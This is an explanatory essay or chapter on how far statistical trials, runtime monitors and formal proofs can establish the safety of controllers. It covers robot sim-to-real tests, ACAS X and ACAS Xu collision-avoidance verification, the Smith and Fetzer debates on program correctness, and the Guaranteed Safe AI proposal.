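Neither of the experiments above involved a physical machine. In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) used two physical robots, one four-legged and the other a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a remote-access laboratory at Georgia Tech. They used the same simple model for both, in which the robot drives forwards or backwards and turns.

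The gap between model and robot was measured by sending the robot to a random position, giving it a random command and comparing its next state with the model's prediction. The largest difference in 600 trials with the wheeled robot was 0.198, in a unit that combines metres and radians.

With 95% confidence, at most 0.5% of all gaps exceed the largest of the 600 measured gaps. To see why, let *q* be a value that 0.5% of all gaps exceed. The largest of 600 independent gaps is below *q* only if all 600 are, which happens with probability 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.05. A larger sample of 2,400 gaps agreed with this limit. The legged robot had only 100 trials, which support a limit of 3% at the same confidence.

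Akella and colleagues then added random errors, up to the size of the measured gap, to every step of the simulation. For each robot, they tried at least ten sets of controllers until one passed hundreds of random scenarios without failing. Passing 300 such scenarios gives 95% confidence that the success rate in simulation is at least 99%. Trying many candidates weakens this confidence, because each unsafe one could pass by chance. A further 20,000 simulated scenarios with the final controllers supported the 99% figure.

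On hardware, the wheeled robot then completed 40 random test scenarios and the legged robot 10, all without failure or further tuning. These are good results for controllers that the team had tested only in simulation, but the inference from 99% in simulation to 99% on the robot has two weak points.

The limit on the gap applies to a single step, but a run can have 200. If each step independently has a 0.5% chance of exceeding the limit, the probability that all 200 stay within it is only 0.37. At the legged robot's rate of 3%, the probability is 0.002. Exceeding the limit once may not cause a crash, but the simulation contains no errors of that size.

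The simulated errors are also independent from step to step, while real ones may persist, like the gusts in the drone example. If a worn wheel pulls the robot 1 centimetre to the left at every step, then without correction the robot is 2 metres off course after 200 steps. If each 1-centimetre error is randomly left or right instead, the errors mostly cancel and typically leave the robot about 14 centimetres off. The adversary in an interval MDP could choose left every time, so a bound computed from the interval MDP would cover the worn wheel.

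### Counting runs without a failure

Trials of the deployed policy avoid the model altogether. If each run fails with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value for which this equals 0.05. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n*:

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
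| 10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 40 | 0.072 | 0.075 |
| 300 | 0.0099 | 0.010 |
| 3,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |

The hardware runs alone therefore show only that the wheeled robot fails in at most 7.2% of scenarios and the legged robot in at most 26%. Supporting a failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

Trials and proofs can produce the same number with different meanings. If a real car completed 96 runs without a crash, the upper bound on its crash probability would be 0.031, the same as the verifier's bound for the cruise-control model. The runs would include braking front cars, wet roads, faulty sensors and rounding errors, as often as these occurred during the trials. The proof includes none of the first three, but it covers every start state in the region, while the trials bound only the average over the starts they drew.

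The 3/*n* rule requires that the policy and its surroundings stay the same. After a software update, the count starts again from zero.

Trials can also test a proof's assumptions instead of the outcome. Suppose the failure probability is at most β when the assumptions hold, and they break in a fraction δ of runs. The deployed policy then fails in at most β + δ of runs. If no assumption breaks in 300 runs, δ is at most about 0.01 with 95% confidence. With β = 0.001, the bound on the failure rate is about 0.011, and a tighter proof could lower it by at most 0.001.

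Measuring δ has a practical advantage over counting crashes, because an assumption can fail without causing a crash. If a front car brakes harder than the model allows, the braking assumption is wrong, even if that car is 100 metres ahead. Some assumptions also have stronger support than a count of runs, such as the limit that tyre grip puts on how hard any ordinary car can brake.

### Monitoring assumptions while the policy runs

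An assumption that held during trials can fail later. Peper and colleagues check their model before deployment, but they also mention methods that assess its validity at run time. Cleaveland and colleagues mention detectors that recognize unfamiliar images. Such monitors check whether the model still applies, whereas ProbGuard relies on its model to predict danger.

Checking the system's motion can be simple, because the verifier has already computed a successor region for each region and action. After each step, the monitor tests whether the measured state lies in the successor region. If it doesn't, the proof no longer covers the rest of the run, and a fallback such as full braking can take over.

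Probabilities are harder to monitor because a single event rarely contradicts them. Suppose the model assumes that an action sticks with probability 0.2, and a monitor raises an alarm if more than 30 of 100 actions stick. If the assumption is correct, the monitor raises a false alarm in about 0.6% of such batches. If the true probability has risen to 0.4, it raises an alarm in about 97% of batches. Since a batch takes 100 actions and the bound covers only 7 steps, the monitor can protect later runs but usually not the one in which the change occurs.

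A monitor also depends on its sensors. Suppose the distance sensor always reads half a metre too much. The predicted and measured gaps are wrong by the same amount, so every reading fits the prediction and the alarm does not sound before the crash. Detecting the error requires a second sensor or an independent measurement of the distance.

Finally, the alarm must come early enough for the fallback to work. At a closing speed of 4 metres per second, the rear car needs 8 metres to brake, so an alarm at a gap of 3 metres is too late. The fallback also changes the deployed policy, which now consists of the original policy, the monitor and the braking rule. A false alarm can cause full braking where the original policy would have accelerated, so the verifier has to analyze all three parts together.

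## Case reports from aircraft collision avoidance

An aircraft collision avoidance system is a monitor with a fallback. It tracks nearby aircraft and advises the pilot to change height or direction when a collision threatens. Large passenger aircraft must carry TCAS, which follows hand-written rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started developing a successor, ACAS X, whose advisories come from solving an MDP. Several groups have since examined ACAS X policies with different methods.

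### How ACAS X computes its advisories

Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) explain the calculation in *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The designers assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and a small one to an advisory, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a steeper climb or descent. A program starts at the moment of the possible collision and works backwards in time. For each action in each state, it averages the later penalties over the possible next states, much like the recursion for p(s, k), and then keeps the action with the lowest total penalty. The calculation takes about 10 minutes on a desktop computer. In flight, the system looks up the stored results once a second.

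The resulting policy minimizes total cost rather than the probability of a collision. For example, if two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the policy may delay its advisory until one has drifted up or down, because an early advisory could be unnecessary or wrong.

Access restrictions kept von Essen and Giannakopoulou (2014), in *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, from studying the current version, so they rebuilt one that the designers had published in 2011. Its MDP covers the last 40 seconds before the aircraft meet horizontally, and assumes the following about the pilot and the other aircraft, the *intruder*:

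- A pilot who receives a new advisory to climb or descend starts to follow it with probability 1/6 in each second. The average delay is 5 seconds, and about 16% of pilots still have not reacted after 10.
- A pilot who has started to follow an advisory follows it exactly. Until then, the climb rate changes at random.
- The intruder's climb rate also changes at random, typically by about 3 feet per second each second. The intruder never reacts to the other aircraft.

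This model does not include pilots who deliberately fly against an advisory, as one did over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. TCAS advised the pilot to climb, but an air traffic controller told the pilot to descend. The pilot descended and collided with an aircraft that was following its own TCAS advisory to descend. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer also warn in *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* that a policy optimized for pilots who always respond the same way can become less safe when real pilots respond differently.

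### Near collisions in the Markov model

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou used probabilistic model checking to calculate the probability that the finished policy fails in this model. They counted a near mid-air collision if the aircraft were within 100 feet vertically when they met horizontally. From the worst start state, the probability was 6.92 × 10⁻⁴. When they considered only runs in which the pilot obeys every advisory immediately, the highest probability was 2.30 × 10⁻⁸, about 30,000 times lower. Almost all of the risk in the model therefore comes from slow pilots, and no analysis of the table can confirm that 1/6 is the right probability for them.

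These figures are not sound bounds. When the next state falls between grid points, the program divides its probability among the surrounding points according to how close they are, and such averaging can err in either direction. To check the result, they also simulated the equations of motion without a grid. The following figures are averages over encounters chosen to make a collision likely:

| Method | Probability of a near collision |
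|---|---|
| Grid with 41 values each for height difference and both climb rates | 4.85 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Grid with 201 heights and 101 values for each climb rate | 2.90 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Simulation, about 39 million runs | 2.48 to 2.58 × 10⁻⁴ |

The grids give conservative estimates here, and the coarser grid's estimate is nearly twice the simulated value. This trend suggests that coarse grids are conservative but does not guarantee it. The simulation removes the grid error but keeps the same assumptions about pilots and intruders.

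With the costs unchanged, the policies computed on finer grids had significantly more near collisions than the original. Their total cost was still lower because the additional detail let them issue fewer alerts.

### Proved safe regions against the real tables

Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, worked with the developers on run 13 of ACAS Xa, the version for aircraft with pilots. They built a *hybrid model* rather than reusing the designers' MDP. It combines continuous motion with sudden changes of advisory and contains no probabilities. In the model, the intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the system knows the position and speed of both aircraft exactly. The pilot must start to comply within a set time and accelerate at no less than a set rate, but may otherwise fly in the most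 dangerous way. A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) worked out a *safe region* for each advisory, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They proved this with a theorem prover for hybrid systems. They then compared the regions with the advisories in the run 13 tables, which store scores for 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. The comparison took 8 days on 480 processor cores.

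A state counted as a *counterexample* if the table's advisory failed the safety condition and another advisory met it. They used a strict condition, under which the advisory must be safe even if the pilot follows it forever, and a milder one, under which a later advisory may still prevent the collision:

| Condition | States compared | Counterexamples | No advisory meets the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
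| Strict | about 196 billion | 14.8 to 15.5 billion | 10.4 to 13.5 billion |
| Milder | 648 billion | 32 to 899 million | 11.0 to 14.2 billion |

The ranges cover 16 combinations of assumptions about the pilot's delay and acceleration. Under the strict condition, almost 8% of the states are counterexamples, but ACAS X often deliberately starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if necessary. Under the milder condition, at most 0.14% of the states are counterexamples. Both conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so neither a counterexample nor a bound above a threshold proves danger.

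Some counterexamples did reveal bad advice. In one, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both hold these rates, the climbing aircraft passes about 560 feet above the intruder. The table's advisory to its pilot is not to climb. If the pilot levels off immediately at a quarter of *g*, the aircraft passes only about 30 feet below the intruder, unless a later advisory corrects the mistake.

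In another case, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table's advisory is to maintain the descent. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to follow this advisory and follows a second one only after 7 seconds, neither the strongest climb nor the strongest descent can then prevent a near collision. An initial advisory of "Do not descend" would have been safe.

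The developers had independently found the fault in the "do not climb" example through simulation and were correcting it in a later version. Jeannin and colleagues turned many of the strict counterexamples into test encounters for the full system, which resolved many of them by issuing later advisories. This result led them to develop the milder condition. They also gave the developers test encounters based on the milder counterexamples, but do not report how many led to changes.

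They call the comparison a thorough test of the tables, not a verification, because it covers only the stored grid points and ACAS X interpolates between them in flight. The assumption about the intruder also limits the result. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, write that earlier analyses severely restricted the intruder's manoeuvres, which limits their guarantees in real encounters.

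### Single decisions of the ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, and the version researchers have studied most advises turns instead of climbs. Its designers trained 45 neural networks that approximate the large table and are together about 1,000 times smaller. Each network has six layers of 50 neurons. It selects a weak or strong turn to either side, or "clear of conflict", based on the intruder's distance, relative position and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.

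In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues presented a program that proves properties of such networks and tested it on an ACAS Xu prototype. One property requires the network to command a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. The program searches for an input that meets this condition but does not produce a turn. Each neuron outputs the larger of 0 and its input, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases. Reluplex splits a neuron into its two cases only when the search requires it. If no violating input exists, the property holds for all the infinitely many inputs that meet the condition.

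In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, Genin, Papusha and colleagues report that about 50 safety-related properties have been verified in this line of work. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) cites the success on ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could verify real-world networks. But a property like the one above concerns a single network output, while a collision depends on a sequence of outputs. Genin and colleagues list the cumulative effect of many decisions as a separate difficulty.

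Suppose an intruder approaches from straight ahead, and a policy alternates each second between a strong left turn and a strong right turn. Every output satisfies the property because it is a turn, but each turn cancels the one before, so the aircraft flies almost straight into the intruder. A policy that waits a second before turning violates the property but may still avoid every collision.

### Collisions in the closed loop

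In the *closed loop*, each advisory changes the aircraft's position, which then determines the network's next input. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed this loop under favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the intruder flies straight at constant speed. Their method works backwards from collisions:

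1. The program rounds the positions, headings and speeds before they reach the network, which leaves a finite number of inputs to check.
2. It divides the collision states into pieces, 1,267,200 of them in the initial attempt.
3. From each piece it goes back one second at a time, and keeps only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the collision.
4. If this trail reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, the program replays the encounter with the original networks and no rounding.

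The program usually found a collision within a minute, and the original networks produced it too, so it was not a false alarm.

In one encounter, a fast intruder approaches a slow aircraft. The network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. A proof that the network turns in this situation would be correct but would not rule out the collision. In another encounter, the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path when the network turns it back. A third collision follows a sudden switch from a weak left to a strong right turn, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

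Both results can therefore be true of the same prototype, because the single-output proofs establish how a network responds to certain inputs, while the replayed encounters show that a sequence of its responses can end in a collision. Bak and Tran replayed the encounters with the networks, not the original table, so the collisions do not show whether the compression or the table's own policy caused them.

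They also proved that the system with rounding has no collisions in their model when the aircraft flies within a narrower range of speeds, 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This guarantee does not cover the original networks without rounding. The proof could also miss a collision between checks, because it checks only once a second and two aircraft approaching each other at 2,400 feet per second cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second.

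Earlier work used an over-approximating abstraction to prove that a simpler system, HorizontalCAS, was safe for one fixed speed per aircraft, which took 227 hours of processor time. For the same speeds, Bak and Tran verified the larger ACAS Xu networks with rounding in about a minute on 128 virtual processors, or roughly 2 hours of processor time. They add that the abstraction would be poor at finding real collisions because its alarms may be false. But it can account for sensor errors, inexact turns and pilot delay, which their own model leaves out.

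### Versions in service and rates of failure

These analyses all examined development versions: a reconstruction of the 2011 design, run 13 of ACAS Xa and an early prototype of the ACAS Xu networks. Flight Safety Foundation (2014) reported that the FAA expected final approval of a performance standard for ACAS X in 2018, and Jeannin and colleagues wrote in 2015 that airliners were due to start using it around 2020. These plans do not establish what entered service. Later versions may lack a fault in run 13 and may have new ones.

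The performance figures also come from simulation. Kochenderfer and colleagues report a *risk ratio* of 0.048 for ACAS X and 0.0896 for TCAS. This is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. If a set of simulated encounters produced 1,000 near collisions without any system, the same set would produce about 48 with ACAS X. Some of those 48 can be encounters that would have been harmless without the system, like the one in which the ACAS Xu network turns the aircraft back into the intruder's path, so a system with a low risk ratio can still issue an advisory that causes a collision.

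They also used radar recordings of more than 100,000 real encounters in which TCAS had issued an alert. Replaying these encounters shows when ACAS X would have advised the pilot, but not how pilots would have responded, because the pilots in the recordings were reacting to TCAS.

A single replayed collision refutes the claim that the prototype never causes one under the stated assumptions. We can't tell from it how often collisions happen, or from the available numbers. The 0.14% counterexample rate in the ACAS Xa tables is a share of grid points, many of which may hardly ever occur in flight. Bak and Tran found about 17 collisions on average in 1.5 million random encounters at equal height, or roughly 1 in 88,000, but they drew all speeds and angles uniformly, and real traffic is not distributed that way. An earlier simulation of the compressed networks, with sensor noise and more realistic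 manoeuvres, gave a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000.

These cases also don't show how common such gaps are among other policies. Jeannin and colleagues note that researchers favour collision avoidance partly because its goal is so clear, and the ACAS Xu networks became a standard benchmark. Their flaws were therefore unusually likely to be found.

Records from aircraft in service could provide a direct estimate of the rate, but it would take about 30,000 independent encounters without a near collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000. This figure comes from the 3/*n* rule and assumes that all the aircraft used the same version.

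## Arguments about what a proof can show of a physical system

The proofs about ACAS Xa assumed that an intruder flies straight at constant speed, but they could not show that real intruders do. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Brian Cantwell Smith argued that every proof about a computer system has this kind of limit. Smith, a computer scientist and philosopher, wrote it for a symposium on accidental nuclear war, and his main example is a false alarm. On 5 October 1960, the American missile warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet attack. In fact, the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals. The people assessing the threat doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York, and no counter-attack followed.

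A proof that the warning program met its specification would not have prevented the alarm, because the program did what its designers intended and the error was in their model of the sky, which omitted the moon.

### Program, model and world

A program and its specification both describe things in terms of a model. According to Smith, a correctness proof shows only that these two descriptions agree, and he wanted computer scientists to call this *relative consistency* instead of correctness. He saw no theory that addressed the separate question of whether the model fits the world.

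A specification can also fail to capture what its writer wanted. Smith describes a program that factors a number C into A and B, with the specification A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, which provably meets the specification. If the writer then excludes 1 as a factor, the program can return −1 and −14. The cruise-control specification has the same problem. Its failure set contains only states in which the rear car is ahead of the front one, so a policy that follows at a distance of one centimetre counts as perfectly safe.

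Simulation can't show that a model fits the world either, because it runs inside the model. Smith therefore sees a proof as added insurance, never as a replacement for experience with the system in its real setting.

He also argues that models have to leave things out to be usable. That is true, but a model can leave something out without being wrong about it. An over-approximation only has to allow what happens, so it can omit the causes. For example, if a verifier lets the front car brake at any rate up to the limit of tyre grip, the model covers any braking caused by drivers, pedestrians or traffic lights, even though it contains none of them.

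This doesn't always work. If the model of the warning system allowed every possible radar echo, nobody could prove that the alarm sounds only during an attack, because some harmless echoes would look like missiles. To get a proof, the designers would have had to write down which echoes they assumed could not occur. Smith grants that attempts at proof often reveal mistakes, but he sees no reason to think that the designers would have thought of the moon.

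### Fetzer's argument

In *Program verification* (*Communications of the ACM*, 1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that deductive proof is suitable for algorithms, which are logical structures, but not for programs, which cause things to happen in physical machines. He concluded that a generally applicable and completely reliable method of guaranteeing what a program will do is "not even a theoretical possibility".

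Bevier, Young and a different Smith condensed the argument into three steps, which Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reports roughly as follows:

1. The purpose of program verification is to guarantee a program's performance by mathematical means.
2. Such a guarantee is possible for algorithms, which no machine can execute, but not for programs, which machines do execute.
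3. Pursuing guarantees that nobody can have gains little and risks a lot.

Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that step 1 described the view of verification's supporters and not his own.

Ten researchers denied holding that view in a letter, *Editorial Process Verification*, which the magazine printed in March 1989. They accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man and said that nobody in the field promised an absolute guarantee about hardware. They added that his argument would count equally against any research that analyses programs without running them. Fetzer replied that he had found the promise in the writings of Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra, two of the field's best-known figures.

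Hoare's statements on this are mixed. In 1969 he wrote that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be found from its text by pure deduction. In a later article he described computers as mathematical machines, then conceded that all the actual evidence was against this picture. The mathematician Richard Dudley pointed out, in a letter that Barwise printed in 1990, that the usual quotation of the 1969 statement dropped the words "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the missing words do not settle the matter, because "environment" can mean the physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them. Fetzer's objection applies to the first meaning, while under the second the deduction is possible but useful only as far as the description fits the surroundings.

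Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, holds that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes testing unnecessary. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, came close to this view in a 1989 draft, *The Very Idea of Program Verification*, where he stated that the goal was to eliminate testing a program on individual cases. However, he also listed ways a verified program can still go wrong: the machine may break, its manual may describe it incorrectly, the compiler or the proof checker may contain errors, and the specification may not describe what the customer wanted.

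### Gates and roads

Bevier and his co-authors disputed step 2. A physical AND gate, the part of a chip that outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, does not always behave like the corresponding mathematical function. But they considered the difference too small to matter, and argued that anyone who denies any link between the gate and the function must also deny that physics is possible.

This reply is strong for gates, which engineers design and test to match the function, but nobody built roads and drivers to match a cruise-control model. Barwise similarly thinks that our models of computers are unusually good, whereas a model of their surroundings may have to include what users believe, want and are physically able to do. He writes that modelling the solar system is easy by comparison. He thinks many of the bugs in programs that reach general use are failures to foresee a situation or a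 use.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, refutes in a few lines the claim that no running program can ever be verified. The argument is that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, one logical step proves that the program meets it. But such a specification excludes nothing, so a broken machine meets it too. Similarly, an upper bound of 1 on the failure probability holds for any car, and proving a smaller bound requires assuming something about the car.

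Much of the dispute was about terminology. Hähnle, in *Program and Code*, proposes "code" for the thing that produces signals in a machine and "program" for the mathematical object. In these terms, a proof applies to a program, and applies to code only through a model. Fetzer could have accepted this, since he said in a later online exchange that he had always allowed for program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, and cited pages of his 1988 article. In his reply to the ten researchers, he also rejected the reading that verification is useless. He wrote that he meant people should not pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. McCarthy and Barwise also call it applied mathematics, so by the end both sides agreed on what a proof establishes but disagreed about its value.

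Proof assistants such as Isabelle, which checked Kohlen and colleagues' code for interval iteration, can now check proofs about programs so that people don't have to read them. This largely answers an older objection by De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979). They argued, in Barwise's summary, that mathematicians trust a theorem because others have read and checked the proof, while nobody wants to read a long and boring proof about a program.

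### The value of a conditional guarantee

The bound of 0.031 is guaranteed for a physical car only if the model is valid. Barwise points out that all applied mathematics works this way, since its theorems hold if the axioms do, and there is usually no way to prove that the axioms hold. Dudley compares this to predicting a satellite's orbit, which a physicist can do very accurately without claiming to prove where the satellite will be.

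McCarthy uses a program that directs aircraft to land to show what the condition contains. An *illocutionary* specification covers only the program's inputs and outputs, for example by requiring that the program not clear an aircraft to land until the previous one has left the runway. A *perlocutionary* specification requires that the aircraft land safely. The terms come from the philosophy of language, where they refer to giving someone an order and getting them to carry it out. Whether the program gives the right orders is a purely mathematical question, but whether the aircraft land safely also depends on sensors, radio links, obedient pilots and the absence of aircraft outside the system. Given a theory of these matters, the second specification may follow from the first, and the theory then contains every assumption that needs checking.

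How useful such a guarantee is depends largely on how often its condition holds. Front cars brake on almost every journey, so a driver learns very little from the cruise-control bound, however tight it is. The driver would learn much more from a model that assumes only that the front car is limited by tyre grip, even if the bound were higher.

Nancy Leveson, one of the ten who signed the letter against Fetzer, later took a position close to Smith's. In a column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, she writes that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, and that formal verification can show only that two formal models are consistent. If she is right, proving that software meets its requirements would prevent few accidents. Her claim about accidents may apply less to neural policies. Engineers write ordinary software to meet its requirements, so the remaining mistakes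 are in the requirements. But a policy trained on a reward can easily violate a requirement that everybody agrees on.

The seL4 operating system kernel has been both formally verified and tested. Smith reported in 1985 that proofs reached programs of a few hundred lines at most, whereas according to Paulson, seL4 is verified in all its functions. Its developers still test the parts that are assumed in the proof, configurations that the proof does not cover, speed, and the way the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to check whether it does what people expected when they wrote the specification. Paulson's evidence suggests that bugs turn up in the unverified parts and not in the verified code.

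He also explains why testing alone is a poor substitute for proof. After a short test drive, a driver can predict fairly well how a car will handle a steep hill or bad weather. Software is more like a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it. Tests can easily miss such a case, but a proof covers it as long as the model includes it.

### The probability that the argument is wrong

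Nobody can prove that the condition holds, but it is possible to say how likely it seems. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates a probability really gives the probability on the assumption that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. Let *w* be the *credence*, or degree of belief, that the argument is flawed. The overall probability is then

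P(failure) = (1 − w) · P(failure if the argument is sound) + w · P(failure if it is flawed).

Suppose a verifier gives a bound of 0.001 and an engineer has a credence of 5% that the model is wrong. If the worst happens whenever the model is wrong, the probability of failure is at most 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 1, or about 0.051. If a wrong model means a 10% chance of failure, it is at most about 0.006. The same calculation for other bounds, again with 5% doubt, gives:

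| Verified bound | A wrong model always means failure | A wrong model means a 10% chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 0.031 | 0.079 | 0.034 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.006 |
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.005 |

A tighter abstraction helps substantially in the upper rows but makes almost no difference in the lower ones. With a bound of 0.001, halving the doubt from 5% to 2.5% helps far more than tightening the abstraction, lowering the figure from 0.051 to 0.026.

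Ord and colleagues list three ways for an argument to fail: a flaw in the theory, a flaw in the modelling and a mistake in the calculation. All three have occurred in verification. The printed proof of Bacci and Parker's Theorem 1 has a faulty step, the cruise-control model has a front car that never brakes, and two model checkers once returned 0.7248 for a probability of 0.75. Bacci and Parker's theorem is still true, so a flaw in an argument does not necessarily make its conclusion false.

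The effect is largest for very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues used the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, as their test case because some people had feared that it could create a black hole and destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. If there is one chance in a million that the reasoning behind this figure is flawed, and one chance in a billion of disaster in that case, the overall probability is still only about 10⁻¹⁵, but that is 10²⁵ times the original figure and hardly depends on it.

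### Credences without data

An obvious objection to the 5% is that no data support it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this objection for probabilities of an AI catastrophe and compares them with the warnings that engineers gave, also without large statistical trials, before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986. Risk managers often have to use imprecise and contested numbers drawn from expert judgement, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is also a choice.

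This is a good reason to use rough numbers, but it does not make any particular number right. We could use past failures to find a better number, and the result would depend on which failures we count. All eight neural-network verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested wrongly confirmed at least one network. Those networks had been altered to fool the verifiers, so we can infer little from the 100% failure rate about ordinary networks.

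Instead of estimating the probability that the model is wrong, an engineer can calculate how high it could be with the policy still passing. If the verified bound on the probability of failure is 0.001 and the limit on the overall probability is 0.01, the policy passes if the model has at most a 0.9% chance of being wrong, even if a wrong model always means failure. People who disagree about whether that chance is 2% or 20% can still agree that the policy does not pass on this basis.

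Trials make the exact figure matter less. Suppose that, if the model is wrong, the policy fails in some fixed but unknown fraction *q* of runs, and that it then completes 40 independent runs without a failure. If *q* is 10%, 40 such runs in a row have a probability of only 0.015, so the engineer can nearly rule this case out. If *q* is 0.1%, the runs do not rule it out, but a wrong model of this kind is no worse than the verified bound. The most troublesome values lie between these, at around 2% or 3%. Working through Bayes' rule for every possible *q* gives these upper limits on the probability that the next run fails, with a verified bound of 0.001:

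| Initial doubt about the model | Before the trials | After 40 runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.051 | 0.0015 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.008 |

Two engineers whose doubts differ by a factor of ten thus both end up with limits below 1%. Without the proof, 40 clean runs support only an upper bound of 7.2% at 95% confidence, as in the hardware trials.

The calculation assumes that later runs resemble the trials, including in how their starting states are drawn. For example, forty quiet nights at Thule with the moon out of the radar's view would have provided no evidence about what happened when the moon rose.

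When the verified bound is 0, as it is for the bouncing ball, the policy never fails within the horizon if the model is right. The credence that the model is right is therefore also a *probability of perfection*. If that credence is 0.99, the chance of completing any number of runs without a failure is at least 0.99, provided that the doubt is about whether the model is right at all and not about how long it will stay right. A policy that fails independently in 1% of runs is equally safe on the first run, but it has only a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure and almost no chance of completing 1,000.

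### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues describe a family of approaches for extending such guarantees far beyond cars and pendulums. Each approach has three parts. A *world model* describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. A *specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* supplies a proof, or other checkable evidence, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. In Bacci and Parker's work, the environment function is a very small world model and the failure set is a very simple specification.

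The argument for the proposal begins with critical infrastructure, which engineers have to build to high safety standards. AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show with adequate evidence that their systems are safe. They consider it plausible that research along these lines could produce that evidence and keep the systems competitive.

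Critics mostly accept the logic of the proofs but doubt the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with one, a prover would need accurate data about the present state of the world. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that one kind of proposal would require the equivalent of a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He argues that biologists do not know what all of human DNA does, and that the model would also have to include quantum chemistry.

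Supporters of formal methods reply that AI is becoming good at proving theorems, translating informal statements into formal ones, and producing verified software and hardware. They add that more capable attackers will make guarantees more necessary. This is a good answer to complaints about how much work proofs take, but a much weaker answer to doubts about the world model, because a faster prover still proves only what follows from its assumptions. AI could also help improve the model by designing experiments and finding errors, but the experiments could run only as fast as the biological and human processes they study.

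A better answer to the critics is that an over-approximation does not need complete rules, as the limit from tyre grip shows for braking. How well this works depends on the task. Suppose an AI system answers questions from the public, and the specification is that nobody comes to harm. Whether anyone does depends on how people use the answers. A model that allows every human reaction includes harmful ones, so its upper bound on the probability of harm is 1. A narrower model needs the psychology of users that Barwise found so difficult in 1989. Smith expected models to do best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called *systematic domains*, such as warehouse stocks or flight paths near an airport, where the objects and relationships are already well defined. He expected much less for negotiations or teaching.

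The problem of a flawed argument also matters when the limit on catastrophe is very low. If the overall limit is one in a million and there is a 1% chance that the world model is wrong, the chance of catastrophe when it is wrong must be below one in ten thousand, even with a verified bound of 0. The developer needs separate evidence for that figure, because the proof covers only the case in which the model is right. The evidence might come from limits on what the system can do or from a way to shut it down that does not rely on the model.

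Both sides welcome verified software. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write it, but he does not regard it as a substitute for work on AI safety. He also thinks developers who built such tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. Dalrymple and colleagues expect guaranteed systems to be competitive. If they are wrong, a developer who spends a year building and testing a world model will lose customers to one who does not. Their proposal to put the burden of proof on every developer above a threshold would remove that disadvantage, but only among developers subject to the same rule.
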